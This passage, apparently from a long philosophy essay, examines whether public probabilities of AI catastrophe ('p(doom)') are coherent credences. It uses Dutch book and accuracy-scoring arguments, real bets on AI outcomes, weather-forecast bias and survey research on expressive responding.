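A person can likewise have one price for buying a ticket on D and a higher one for selling it. Hájek's opening version of the argument assumes that a person's highest buying price equals their lowest selling price. Suppose instead that the researcher's prices are as follows.

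| Ticket | Would buy for up to | Would sell for at least |
|---|---|---|
| D | $10 | $30 |
| A | $20 | $50 |

This researcher could say "30%" when thinking about what they would charge to insure someone against catastrophe, and "20%" when thinking about what they would stake on AI arriving. The critic's book then fails, because the researcher would refuse to buy a ticket on D for $30 or sell a ticket on A for $20. No other book works either, since credences of 0.2 in D and 0.35 in A are coherent and make every trade in the table fair or favourable to the researcher.

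It is hard to defend most actual speakers this way. Hinton, for example, has never quoted a selling price. But a critic who finds that someone's public probabilities don't add up still has to show that the person would both buy and sell bets at the price each one implies.

### Whether a credence fixes a price

Even if the researcher admits that the figures were credence reports, the critic still has to show that a credence of 0.30 implies a price of $30. Hájek lists several circumstances in which the price can differ from the credence. It may never be possible to settle the bet, or making it may bring some benefit besides the winnings. A person may also think that betting is connected with the event.

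In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Lina Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss a version of the last difficulty, that a person's credence in an event may differ from their credence that it would happen if they bet on it. Elliot gives the example of a large bet on getting eight hours' sleep, which might well keep you awake. Similarly, the head of an AI company who staked a fortune on superhuman AI arriving by 2036 would have a new reason to build it. The price they would pay for the ticket could then be higher than their credence before anyone mentioned a bet.

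In 2007, Eriksson and Hájek argued against defining credences by bets. They imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences. The monk can be more confident of rain than of snow, yet he would not pay for a bet on either because he doesn't care whether he wins. If a credence were a willingness to bet, he could not have any credences. Hájek compares the betting definition with behaviourism, the attempt to define states of mind by the behaviour that goes with them.

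The critic can still support the premise in another way. David Christensen, in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), replaces the definition with a claim about justification. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet in which the person puts up $200 against the bookmaker's $100. The person may have good reasons to refuse the bet, such as a dislike of risk, and may never bet on anything. Other things being equal, though, they should judge the odds fair.

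The rest of Christensen's argument has two steps. First, if someone can work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to guarantee that a person betting at a set of odds loses money, there is something wrong with the odds. Second, if one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds as fair, there is something wrong with the beliefs. Christensen doesn't present the argument as conclusive proof, but it does explain what is wrong with a monk who is more confident of D than of A, even though he would never buy a ticket.

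Christensen also argues against treating betting preferences as part of what a credence is. Anyone who finds coherence an interesting requirement must think a person can be very confident of a claim and less confident of a weaker one that follows from it. If so, a belief can exist without some of the other beliefs that ought to accompany it, and there seems to be no good reason to insist that it can't also exist without the appropriate betting preferences.

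According to Hájek, Susan Vineberg objects that "sanctioning as fair" is vague, and that attempts to make it precise bring preferences back in. Calling odds fair may just mean that a person should be indifferent between the two sides of the bet, and indifference is a preference. Even if Christensen can answer this, the argument still starts from a credence. A number stated to alarm an audience doesn't sanction any odds, just as "I've told you a million times" doesn't sanction a bet that there were a million occasions. Removing actual betting from the argument therefore answers the objection that nobody has to bet, but leaves the objection that the speaker wasn't reporting a belief.

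### Whether prices add

Accepting two bets separately doesn't always commit a person to accepting them together. In Hájek's example, neither of two prizes is enough for your bus fare home but both together are, so the pair is worth more to you than the sum of their separate values. Someone might also be confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but know that she hates it when he bets on politics. Once he has bet on Labour, he has reason to pay less for a bet on her mood.

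Skyrms replies to the first kind of case by measuring the payouts in utility, the value they have for the person, instead of in money. A quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid when mixed, but nobody takes this to refute arithmetic. In the same way, two prizes can be worth more or less together than separately, while the utilities still add. Hájek notes that utility is usually defined through a theorem about a person's preferences, and that this theorem already yields an argument for probabilism. The Dutch book argument might then be unnecessary.

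Neither example helps the researcher much. A critic can shrink the tickets until they pay $1 each, so that the researcher loses ten cents in two of the outcomes and $1.10 in the third. Few people would say that how much they value a dollar depends on having another ten cents. It is also hard to see why buying a small ticket on extinction should change anyone's credence that superhuman AI will arrive.

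### Whether a sure loss shows a defect of reason

The loss is sure only if someone makes the bets. The researcher can refuse to bet, or live among people too kind or too lazy to exploit the incoherence. Hájek compares the argument, when read as financial advice, to warning people that if they go to Venice, they face the possibility of a painful death there. The warning is true, but whether to go depends on how likely such a death is. Even a large, certain loss might show a practical fault rather than a fault in reasoning. Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortured everyone whose credences were incoherent. It would then be prudent to be coherent, but the torture wouldn't show that incoherent people reason badly.

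Hájek found a further problem. If someone's prices are incoherent, there is also a set of bets at those prices that guarantees them a profit. Suppose the critic reverses both trades, buying the ticket on D from the researcher for $30 and selling them the ticket on A for $20. The researcher then gains $110 if AI arrives and people survive, and $10 if D happens or nobody builds AI. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems an equally good reason not to be.

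He repairs the argument by assuming that people accept any bet that is fair or better, not only bets at exactly their fair price. Coherent people can then also make sure gains from a generous opponent. Someone with a coherent credence of 0.1 in an event would buy a $100 ticket on it for $5 and a $100 ticket against it for $85, spending $90 to collect $100. But only incoherent people can suffer a sure loss, because a coherent person expects to gain or break even on every bet they accept.

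This restores the asymmetry without explaining why a loss that may never happen should matter. Ramsey's answer, which Skyrms and Brad Armendt defend, is that a person open to a Dutch book values the same thing in two ways. The researcher would pay $30 for a ticket that wins only if superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone, but would sell a ticket for $20 that wins in that case and in others. This is like valuing a cinema voucher for Saturday at $30 and one for either day of the weekend at $20. Something is wrong with these valuations even if the cinema has closed and the vouchers can't be used.

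Some sure losses are compatible with good reasoning. Someone who can't calculate the billionth decimal digit of π can sensibly have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. But mathematics settles the answer, so if they post any price between $0 and $100 for a $100 bet on it, an opponent who has done the calculation can choose a side that can't lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such cases to distinguish the odds a person should post from the credence they should have. Someone who must post odds and accept every bet might do better to guess and post 0 or 1, though neither would reflect their evidence.

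The researcher can't excuse the inconsistency by saying the calculation was difficult. AI can't kill anyone before it exists, and anyone who understands both figures can see this without a computer. If the two numbers are credences and mean what they appear to mean, the Dutch book argument is a fair criticism of them.

### Bets that nobody can collect

The critic's first table doesn't account for the researcher being dead if superhuman AI kills everyone, and so unable to collect the $100 from the ticket on D. The researcher should therefore pay nothing for that ticket, however likely they think D is.

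The same consideration distorts the price of the ticket on A. Suppose a coherent person has a credence of 0.1 in D and 0.5 in A, and money keeps its ordinary value for them as long as people survive. They would value the ticket on D at $0 and the ticket on A at $40, because they could spend the winnings only if AI arrived and people survived, which they give a 40% chance. A critic who read credences off these prices would conclude that the person gave extinction no chance.

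The critic can rebuild the Dutch book with tickets that pay only if people survive. By the rule for negations, the researcher should price a ticket on "not A" at $80 and a ticket on "not D" at $70. The critic sells the researcher the "not A" ticket and buys the "not D" ticket from them.

| Outcome | Ticket prices | Ticket on "not A" | Ticket on "not D" | Researcher's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
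| Superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone | −$10 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| Superhuman AI arrives and people survive | −$10 | $0 | −$100 | −$110 |
| Nobody builds superhuman AI | −$10 | +$100 | −$100 | −$10 |

The losses are the same as in the first table. If everyone dies, neither ticket pays, but the researcher has still had $10 less to spend in the meantime. Accounting for interest reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. If waiting until 2036 makes the tickets worth a quarter less, the prices fall to $60 and $52.50, and the researcher starts $7.50 down.

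The rebuilt book does depend on the researcher accepting $70 for "not D", a figure the critic got by subtracting the stated 30% from 100%. An incoherent researcher might instead price "not D" at $85, which is consistent with $80 for "not A", so the survival tickets would produce no loss. Their 85% for survival would contradict their 30% for extinction, but the critic could profit from that contradiction only with a ticket on D, which nobody would buy. Christensen's version avoids this difficulty because it concerns the odds that a person's credences would make fair for someone who valued only money, and valued it equally in every outcome. Such a person is hard to imagine after the end of the world, but the argument doesn't require anyone to bet with one.

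AI bets that pay out in ordinary circumstances are easier to interpret. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The side betting on growth breaks even at a probability of 60,000/300,000 = 20%, so if money were the only consideration, MacAskill's credence would be at least 20% and Moll's at most 20%.

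Even here, the value of money may depend on who wins. In a year of explosive growth, the winners might already be so much richer that another $240,000 would matter less to them than it does now. If each dollar were worth half as much to them, the $240,000 would count as $120,000, and MacAskill's side would need a credence of one third to break even, because 1/3 × $120,000 equals 2/3 × $60,000. A bet at agreed odds also only sets a limit on each person's credence. It doesn't show that either would willingly have taken the other side, which a Dutch book requires.

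### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

People who disagree about extinction can still bet on it if the optimist pays first. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. In effect, Yudkowsky sold Caplan a ticket for $100 that pays $200 if the world survives.

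Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the world has a 50% chance of ending by 2030, so taking the bet suggests that he thought the chance was at least that high. But money in 2017 was worth more to most people than money in 2030. If he discounts the future at 2% a year, the $200 was worth about $155 when he made the bet, and he breaks even at a 35% chance. At 5.5%, the $200 was worth about $100, so the bet was acceptable even to someone certain that the world would survive. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

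The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. His question undermines even the 35%. Extinction would cancel any debt, so a high credence in doom is a reason to borrow but not to choose a more expensive lender. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at less than 5.5% above inflation, an ordinary loan would have been a better deal than Caplan's at every probability of doom.

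Yudkowsky gave a different reason for the bet: he wanted to "exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability" by having Caplan bet on the survival of the world. Caplan had won all of his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two in 2016, each for several thousand dollars, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. The terms required Caplan to mention this purpose when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", meaning a firm view about how likely doom was.

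He did allow that people might draw some conclusion from it. When he jokingly wondered what to ask of Caplan's winning streak, the world's survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably request. That suggests real pessimism about the date, but nothing as definite as 50% or 35%. The bet also doesn't cover doom after 2030, so it can't conflict with the figure of over 95% that lists of p(doom)s attribute to him.

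A small bet is a cheap way to make a point. Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 10% would expect to repay $180 on average for Caplan's $100, a loss of $80 before any allowance for interest. Many campaigners would think a public exchange with a well-known economist about the end of the world was worth $80. One of Caplan's readers made much the same complaint, that betting a trivial sum is not a costly signal of sincere belief.

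Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, has since taken the bet on terms that are harder to explain as a loan. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. That would double Caplan's money in under four years, a real return of at least 19% a year. If Colbourn discounts the future at 2%, he breaks even when the chance of doom is around 46%.

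His credence may well be that high. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a forum post by his opponent in another bet, quotes him as saying that AGI is zero to five years away and that the chance of doom given AGI is about 90%. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in those five years, and doom follows immediately, the chance of doom is 54% within three years and 72% within four. The opponent put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million.

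The bet with this opponent was for €10,000 and runs only to the end of 2027. Colbourn wrote in the comments that he had made "an exception on timelines" to get the first bet of its kind made, and that he would have been more comfortable with five years. When a commenter who was also concerned about AI offered him a similar bet, Colbourn replied that its "signalling value" would be higher against someone who wasn't. He may still have expected to win the first bet, but his credence alone did not determine the terms he accepted.

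So a bet can be expressive too, and in an extreme case a person could choose a Dutch book. Suppose an activist sells a $100 ticket on survival until 2030 for $50, at Caplan's odds, and then pays $80 for a $100 ticket on nobody building superhuman AI by then. They lose $30 if nobody builds it, $130 if someone builds it and people survive, and $30 if it kills everyone. If they thought both prices were fair, they made the researcher's mistake. But if they knew about the loss and accepted it because the first bet would get their warning into the newspapers, they paid at least $30 for publicity, and their credences could be coherent.

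## The accuracy argument, premise by premise

The Dutch book argument depends on what would happen if people bet at their credences. Critics had complained that losing money has no bearing on whether someone's beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepted the complaint and offered an argument that doesn't involve bets. He argued that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Williams, in *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, finds this a plausible explanation of why anyone should criticise people for inconsistency at all.

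The accuracy argument's premises are that credences aim at the truth, that a certain kind of score measures how close they come to it, and that nobody should hold credences when a different set is sure to score better. To use the argument against someone's p(doom), a critic must again add the premise that the stated figures are credences.

### Guesses and estimates

An outright belief is either right or wrong, and Joyce says that a false one is no better for being close to the truth. Credences can be more or less accurate. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6, though neither was exactly right.

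Joyce explains this with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits is just as wrong if they get three as if they get ten. An estimate only has to be close, so 3.27 hits can be a good estimate even though nobody can get 0.27 of a hit. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a number that is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2036 can't be exactly right, but if people survive, it will have been closer than 0.3.

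On this view, rational people try to hold the credences they judge likely to be at least as accurate overall as any alternative. They are rarely certain of anything, because being certain of something false is the worst possible error.

### Scoring the researcher

The researcher from the opening example put D (superhuman AI kills everyone by 2036) at 0.30 and A (someone builds it by then) at 0.20. The score for the pair is the sum of the Brier scores of the two figures. If D happens, A happens too, and the total is (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.20)² = 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. A coherent person who put both at 0.25 would do better.

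| Outcome | Score of 0.30 and 0.20 | Score of 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives and kills everyone | 1.13 | 1.125 |
| Superhuman AI arrives and people survive | 0.73 | 0.625 |
| Nobody builds superhuman AI | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Lower scores are better, so the coherent pair accuracy-dominates the researcher's. De Finetti proved that under the Brier score, every incoherent set of figures is dominated by a coherent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a more general theorem. Under any continuous, strictly proper score, each incoherent set has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

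### Which score measures accuracy

The result depends on the score. An obvious alternative to the Brier score adds up the distances between each credence and the truth without squaring them. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three outcomes in the table. Whichever one happens, their total is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives all three outcomes a probability of 0, though one of them has to happen, gets a lower, and so more accurate, total of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* uses an example like this to show that, by this measure, an incoherent person can be more accurate than a coherent one in every outcome. The Brier score reverses the ranking, giving the coherent person 0.67 and the incoherent person 1.

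Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to reject plain distance. In 1998, Joyce required that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them be more accurate than either. Patrick Maher replied in 2002 that Joyce's reasoning showed only that the halfway set can't be less accurate. With that weaker requirement, the argument for coherence fails.

Later versions, including the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's, use strictly proper scores. A score is strictly proper if people with coherent credences always expect their own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score has this property. If someone's credence in an event is b, the score they expect from any figure p is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which equals b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals b. Plain distance from the truth isn't strictly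 proper. A person whose credence is 0.3 expects a distance of 0.42 for the figure 0.3 but only 0.30 for the figure 0, so they would expect to become more accurate by ruling the event out.

Joyce argued in 2009 that a measure of accuracy has to be proper. He reasoned that any coherent credence could be the only reasonable one to hold, as 30% is for someone who learns that the chance of an event is exactly 30%. If that person expected another credence to be just as accurate, they could switch to it without new evidence. Hájek objected that not every coherent set of credences could be a set of chances. Pettigrew and Williams start instead from a remark of Ramsey's about someone who thinks the same way about all yellow toadstools. This person's best credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A general form of this idea, together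 with two technical conditions, leads to the strictly proper scores.

There are many such scores, and different replacements for the same incoherent credences can do better under different scores. Someone might therefore keep their credences, arguing that no single replacement is better by every score. The researcher can't easily argue this, because putting both D and A at 0.2515 beats their pair in every outcome by the three best-known proper scores, the Brier, the logarithmic and the spherical.

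### Degrees of incoherence

The researcher's guaranteed loss of accuracy is tiny. On a scale where the worst possible total is 2, the coherent pair is better by 0.105 if AI arrives and people survive, but by only 0.005 in the other two outcomes. That 0.005 is also the squared distance between the two pairs, 0.05² + 0.05². According to Molinari, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, a person's distance from coherence, measured in a suitable way, is in general equal to the guaranteed accuracy they miss out on.

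When someone's figure for D exceeds their figure for A, the guaranteed loss is half the square of the gap. The loss is 0.005 for a gap of 10 percentage points, 0.08 for a gap of 40 points, and 0.00005 for a gap of one point, which might come from rounding.

Being wrong about the world can worsen a score far more than incoherence does. Suppose a second researcher coherently gives 0.60 for D and 0.90 for A. If nobody builds superhuman AI by 2036, their score is 1.17, nine times as bad as the incoherent researcher's 0.13. Proving that someone is incoherent shows that they could have scored slightly better in every case, but they could still be the best forecaster in a group.

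Julia Staffel has developed a theory of degrees of incoherence. *Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson's review of her book on the subject, centers on the contrast between a dream job, where coming second brings no benefit, and learning a language, where every improvement helps. Staffel thinks coherence is like learning a language. Her paper *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) compares several measures, including the distance to the nearest coherent set and the sure loss from a Dutch book as a share of the stakes. By the Dutch book measure, the researcher would lose $10 on two $100 tickets, or 5% of the stakes. With a gap of 40 points they would lose 20%, four times as much, whereas by squared distance they would be sixteen times as incoherent.

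Staffel and Glauber De Bona showed that moving straight towards the nearest coherent set makes a person both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever happens. If the researcher changed the figures to 0.29 and 0.21, the score would improve in all three outcomes. Other repairs can reduce accuracy. Lowering D to 0.20 and keeping A at 0.20 would make the researcher fully coherent, but would worsen the score from 1.13 to 1.28 if D happened.

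It may still be the right repair. If the 20% came from months of work on timelines and the 30% from a bad night's sleep, the researcher should change the 30%. Joyce has made the same point by noting that someone can say the weather is better in Churchill, Manitoba, than in Vostok, Antarctica, without recommending Churchill. The table shows that 0.25 and 0.25 is better than the researcher's pair, but it does not show whether the evidence supports it.

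Closeness to coherence may also be a poor measure of how well credences guide decisions. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are incoherent, because they sum to 0.994, while 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent. Suppose Joshua must choose between an option that pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, and one that loses him 1 for heads and pays 6 for tails. Given the real chances, the expected payoff is 3.8 for the first option and 4.6 for the second. He would choose the second with the incoherent credences and the first with the coherent ones. Konek notes that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters may both be perfectly coherent, though the superforecasters' credences are much better guides to action. He suggests using proper scores, instead of the size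 of the sure loss, to measure how well credences guide decisions.

For many decisions about AI, the researcher's incoherence would make no difference. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of D is above 5%, people who put that chance at 25% and at 30% will both take it. The incoherence matters more for a decision that depends on how the researcher's two figures compare, such as whether to prepare for a world in which superhuman AI arrives and people survive. The figures imply a negative probability for that world.

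People with limited time may even have to give up some coherence to be accurate. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* illustrates this with ways of judging which of two cities is larger. A quick method is to go through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, and stop at the first one that favours either city. Waiting until one city leads by two clues is probably more accurate, but a person who does this may judge that A is larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. People who use different methods for different problems may also get answers that don't fit together.

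The researcher might have estimated A from trends in AI performance and D by weighing arguments about whether people could control such a system. Each method could be the best available for its question. At least one figure would still need to change because the two conflict, but using one method for both questions might make both answers worse.

### Scoring a number that has another aim

The accuracy argument doesn't involve bets, so it avoids most of the problems with them. A monk who doesn't care about money can still have inaccurate credences, and it doesn't matter that nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end. But the argument does require the figures to be credences. Joyce distinguishes the numbers people report from their degrees of belief, and the argument is about what Joyce calls an "accuracy miser", someone who wants their credences to be as close to the truth as possible.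 A researcher who says "30%" to alarm people may also want accurate credences, but saying "30%" isn't an attempt to get them.

Anyone can still score the announced number, because scoring requires only the number and the outcome. If the researcher published 0.30 and 0.20, then 0.25 and 0.25 would have been better forecasts, whatever the reason for publishing them. But the speaker's aim affects whether a bad score gives them a reason to change the number. A speaker who wanted to raise the alarm, and succeeded, may have no such reason.

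A warning can also change the outcome. The table compares two pairs of figures within each row, which assumes that the choice of figures doesn't affect which row comes true. Suppose that saying "30%" would frighten governments into stopping superhuman AI, but that if the researcher said "25%", the AI would arrive and people would survive. The incoherent pair would then score 0.13 and the coherent one 0.625. Philosophers have discussed similar cases, in which a mind reader arranges the facts to punish people with coherent credences, and several restrict the accuracy argument to cases where a person's credences don't affect the facts. Five percentage points would hardly sway a government, so this excuse is weak for the researcher, though it would be stronger for someone who said 30% instead of 3%.

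### A 20% chance of rain

Weather forecasts are a good test of how much a score reveals, because forecasters publish so many and their outcomes are soon known. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts that the American broadcaster published online over 14 months with records from 42 places. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The average same-day forecast was 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time. This gap of 5.2 percentage points grew to 8.6 points between April and September.

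The Daily Omnivore's *wet bias* (2014) describes the error as deliberate. On this account, forecasters whose models show a 5% chance of rain may report 20%, and the channel has admitted doing this. If so, the 20% resembles a p(doom) that a speaker has raised to get people's attention.

The exaggeration makes the forecasts worse. If it rains 5.5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5.5% gets an average Brier score of 0.052, and one who always says 20% gets 0.073. The channel gave the 20% forecast 4,930 times out of 17,338, so correcting it alone would have improved the average same-day score from 0.095 to about 0.089. Even uncorrected, the same-day forecasts were useful, scoring 36% better than a forecaster who stated the average frequency of rain every day.

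Forecasts with a wet bias, which overstate the chance of rain, could also be coherent. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain and an 80% chance of no rain breaks no rule of probability, no matter how rarely it rains. Bickel and Kim had to compare the forecasts with the actual weather to find the bias.

We can't tell from the score why the forecasters said 20%. Someone who believed 5% but exaggerated to 20% would get the same score as someone who mistakenly believed 20%. Bickel and Kim suggest a third explanation. The channel's forecasters edited descriptions rather than percentages, for example changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program appears to have treated all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent, because they all counted as dry. A forecaster could therefore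 have published "20%" without believing it or intending to mislead anyone.

The channel's forecasts for eight and nine days ahead often gave a 60% chance of rain and hardly ever 50%. A computer produced these forecasts and people rarely edited them, so nobody's beliefs or motives on the day can explain this odd pattern.

The pattern of errors can still count against a motive. Suppose forecasters dislike being wrong on wet days more than on dry ones, perhaps because viewers complain about ruined picnics. If an error on a wet day bothers them 4.75 times as much, a forecaster with a credence of 5% does best to announce 20%. But the same forecaster would announce 60% with a credence of only 24%, so it would rain on far fewer than 60% of the days given that forecast. Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right, so a general dislike of unexpected rain doesn't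 fit the record. A habit of exaggerating only small chances would fit it, and so would the program.

The same kind of forecast can also have a quite different record in another setting. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) report in *TWC West* that in the western United States between 2008 and 2010, it rained after 16% of the channel's "20%" forecasts. That figure covers forecasts for one to nine days ahead but not same-day ones, so it doesn't show that the channel had corrected the earlier bias.

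No speaker has a comparable record on AI catastrophe. If someone gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and humanity survives, they will score 0.01, and someone who said 1% will score 0.0001, which is better. But we can't tell from one outcome whether the first person exaggerated, just as we can't tell from one dry day whether a 20% forecast of rain was too high.

### When a score rewards honesty

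A score can give people a reason to state their beliefs in advance, although it can't reveal a belief after the fact. Joyce describes a game devised by de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage. A miser who wants only money and values every dollar equally receives $1 for stating some probabilities, then pays back a penalty equal to the average Brier score once the truth is known. In Joyce's example, the miser states 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation, and loses 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Stating 0.7 and 0.3 would save a penny either way.

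The miser therefore has a reason to state coherent figures. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the miser also expects the smallest penalty on any one proposition from stating their actual credence in it. Forecasting tournaments use proper scores for this reason. These two incentives conflict if the miser's credences are incoherent. Considering each proposition separately, a miser who shared the researcher's credences would expect the smallest penalties from reporting 0.30 for D and 0.20 for A, but would be sure to save money by reporting 0.25 for both. A coherent report therefore doesn't prove that the miser's credences are coherent.

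The reward for honesty is also small when the exaggeration is small. Someone with a credence of 5% who says "10%" adds (0.10 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 to their expected penalty, a quarter of a cent in the miser's game. Anyone who cared at all about warning people would pay that. The game reveals a player's beliefs only if the player wants nothing that a false report could bring, but most people who state a p(doom) in public want to influence someone.

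Even someone who cares only about minimizing a penalty has no reason to be honest if the penalty is never applied. A speaker who gives a probability of extinction by 2100 may not expect to be alive when anyone can score it. People can also score forecasts of extinction only if they survive. A speaker with a credence of b in extinction therefore expects a penalty of (1 − b)p² for stating p. This is smallest when p is 0, so even a speaker who is 90% sure of extinction would minimize the expected penalty by stating a probability of 0.

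Conditional warnings avoid most of the penalty in a different way. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40% if companies carry on as they are, but says "60%". If companies did carry on and people could score the forecast afterwards, the exaggeration would add 0.04 to the expected penalty. But if the speaker is 90% sure that governments will intervene, there is only a 10% chance that anyone will score the forecast, and the expected added penalty falls to 0.004.

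A timeline is much easier to score than a forecast of extinction. If people are alive in 2036, they will be able to check whether anyone has built superhuman AI, so a forecaster who cares about their record has a reason to be honest about the timeline that they don't have for D. If such a forecaster gave the researcher's two figures, there would be more reason to doubt the 30%.

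## Evidence on whether stated probabilities are sincere

Scoring a forecast doesn't show whether the forecaster believed it. Survey researchers test for sincerity by changing the conditions under which people answer, for example by paying them to be accurate, and checking whether the answers change. Most of this work concerns American party politics, because supporters of the two parties often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment has risen.

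These researchers are looking for what they call expressive responding. According to Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, an answer usually counts as expressive only if the person gives it to support their side and it misrepresents what they privately think. Someone can state a p(doom) to support their side and still sincerely believe it. To show that a p(doom) is expressive, a critic therefore needs evidence that the speaker would give a different number if they cared only about accuracy.

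Sometimes the truth is so obvious that a wrong answer is enough evidence of insincerity. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham 2026) describes an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. In Florida, another team compared voters' answers with official records and found that many Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Republican politicians were attacking postal voting at the time. Researchers have no photograph or official record to check people's answers about AI catastrophe against.

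A third technique, which would be easier to use on questions about AI, is to let people express their concern before asking them for a probability. A diner who has had terrible food and excellent service may call the service terrible if the form asks only about service, but may rate it more honestly if the form asks about the food first. Researchers could likewise ask one group how worried they are about AI and whether governments should slow it down, then ask for a probability of catastrophe. If this group gave lower probabilities than people who were asked only for a probability, some of the second group had probably been using the number to express their worry.

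### Paying people to be right

The best-known experiments pay people for correct answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked Americans about economic conditions, and John Bullock and colleagues published similar experiments the same year. Both teams found that payment brought Democrats' and Republicans' answers closer together.

| Experiment | Partisan bias without payment | Partisan bias with payment |
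|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, first study | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, second study, president not mentioned | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Bullock and colleagues, first study | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second study | 14.5 | 5.8 |

Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of questions on which people made errors that suited their party, minus the percentage on which their errors suited the other party. Bullock and colleagues measured the gap between the two parties' average answers, as a percentage of the scale.

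In the second study by Prior and colleagues, asking people to be accurate, without paying them, reduced the bias to 3.4 points. But when the question mentioned that George W. Bush was president, neither the request nor payment had any effect. Asking for accuracy also made no significant difference in the study by Bullock and colleagues, where the payment was entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate.

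Bullock and colleagues also paid people for saying "don't know". Nearly half of the answers were then "don't know", and the gap fell to 2.8 points. But the researchers placed everyone who said "don't know" at the middle of the scale. If a random half of the ordinary payment group had moved to the middle, the gap would have fallen from 5.8 to 2.9 points without anyone else changing their answer. So the extra reduction probably reflects how many people were guessing, and is little evidence of whether anyone was lying.

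Graham has since reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies, with about 71,000 respondents. Across all the techniques, the average difference between the parties was about 19% of the scale without treatment and 14% with it. Payment removed about a third of the bias, the most of any common technique. Graham expected people with stronger party loyalties to exaggerate more, whether through deliberate misreporting or reasoning in their party's favour, but found little evidence that they did.

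When payment shrinks a gap, at least some people's first answers were not the best they could give. They may have known a better answer and hidden it, but payment may instead have made them think harder, look the answer up, or guess what the researchers would count as correct. The remaining gap is also hard to interpret, because the reward may have been too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting a party.

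Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, concluded that much of the partisan bias in answers to factual questions comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour. They gave 1,253 people nine questions on matters such as Obama's birthplace and global warming. In the version that most resembled a commercial poll, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when it suited their party. The gap fell to 21 points when the researchers added a "don't know" option, discouraged guessing, and no longer mentioned that some people believed the wrong answer. Prior and colleagues, who included Sood, had earlier put more emphasis on people who knew the truth and chose not to give it.

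Malka and Adelman instead point out that the early experiments mostly used questions on which the parties differed only slightly, and that payment tends to have less effect on the questions partisans care most about. They also doubt that a hidden correct belief has much influence on what people do. In their view, people have stable political loyalties and use factual claims to justify them, so someone who can no longer defend one claim will switch to another. If that applies to AI, a person might lower their stated probability from 30% to 5% when paid for accuracy and still oppose AI development just as strongly, now because of its effect on jobs.

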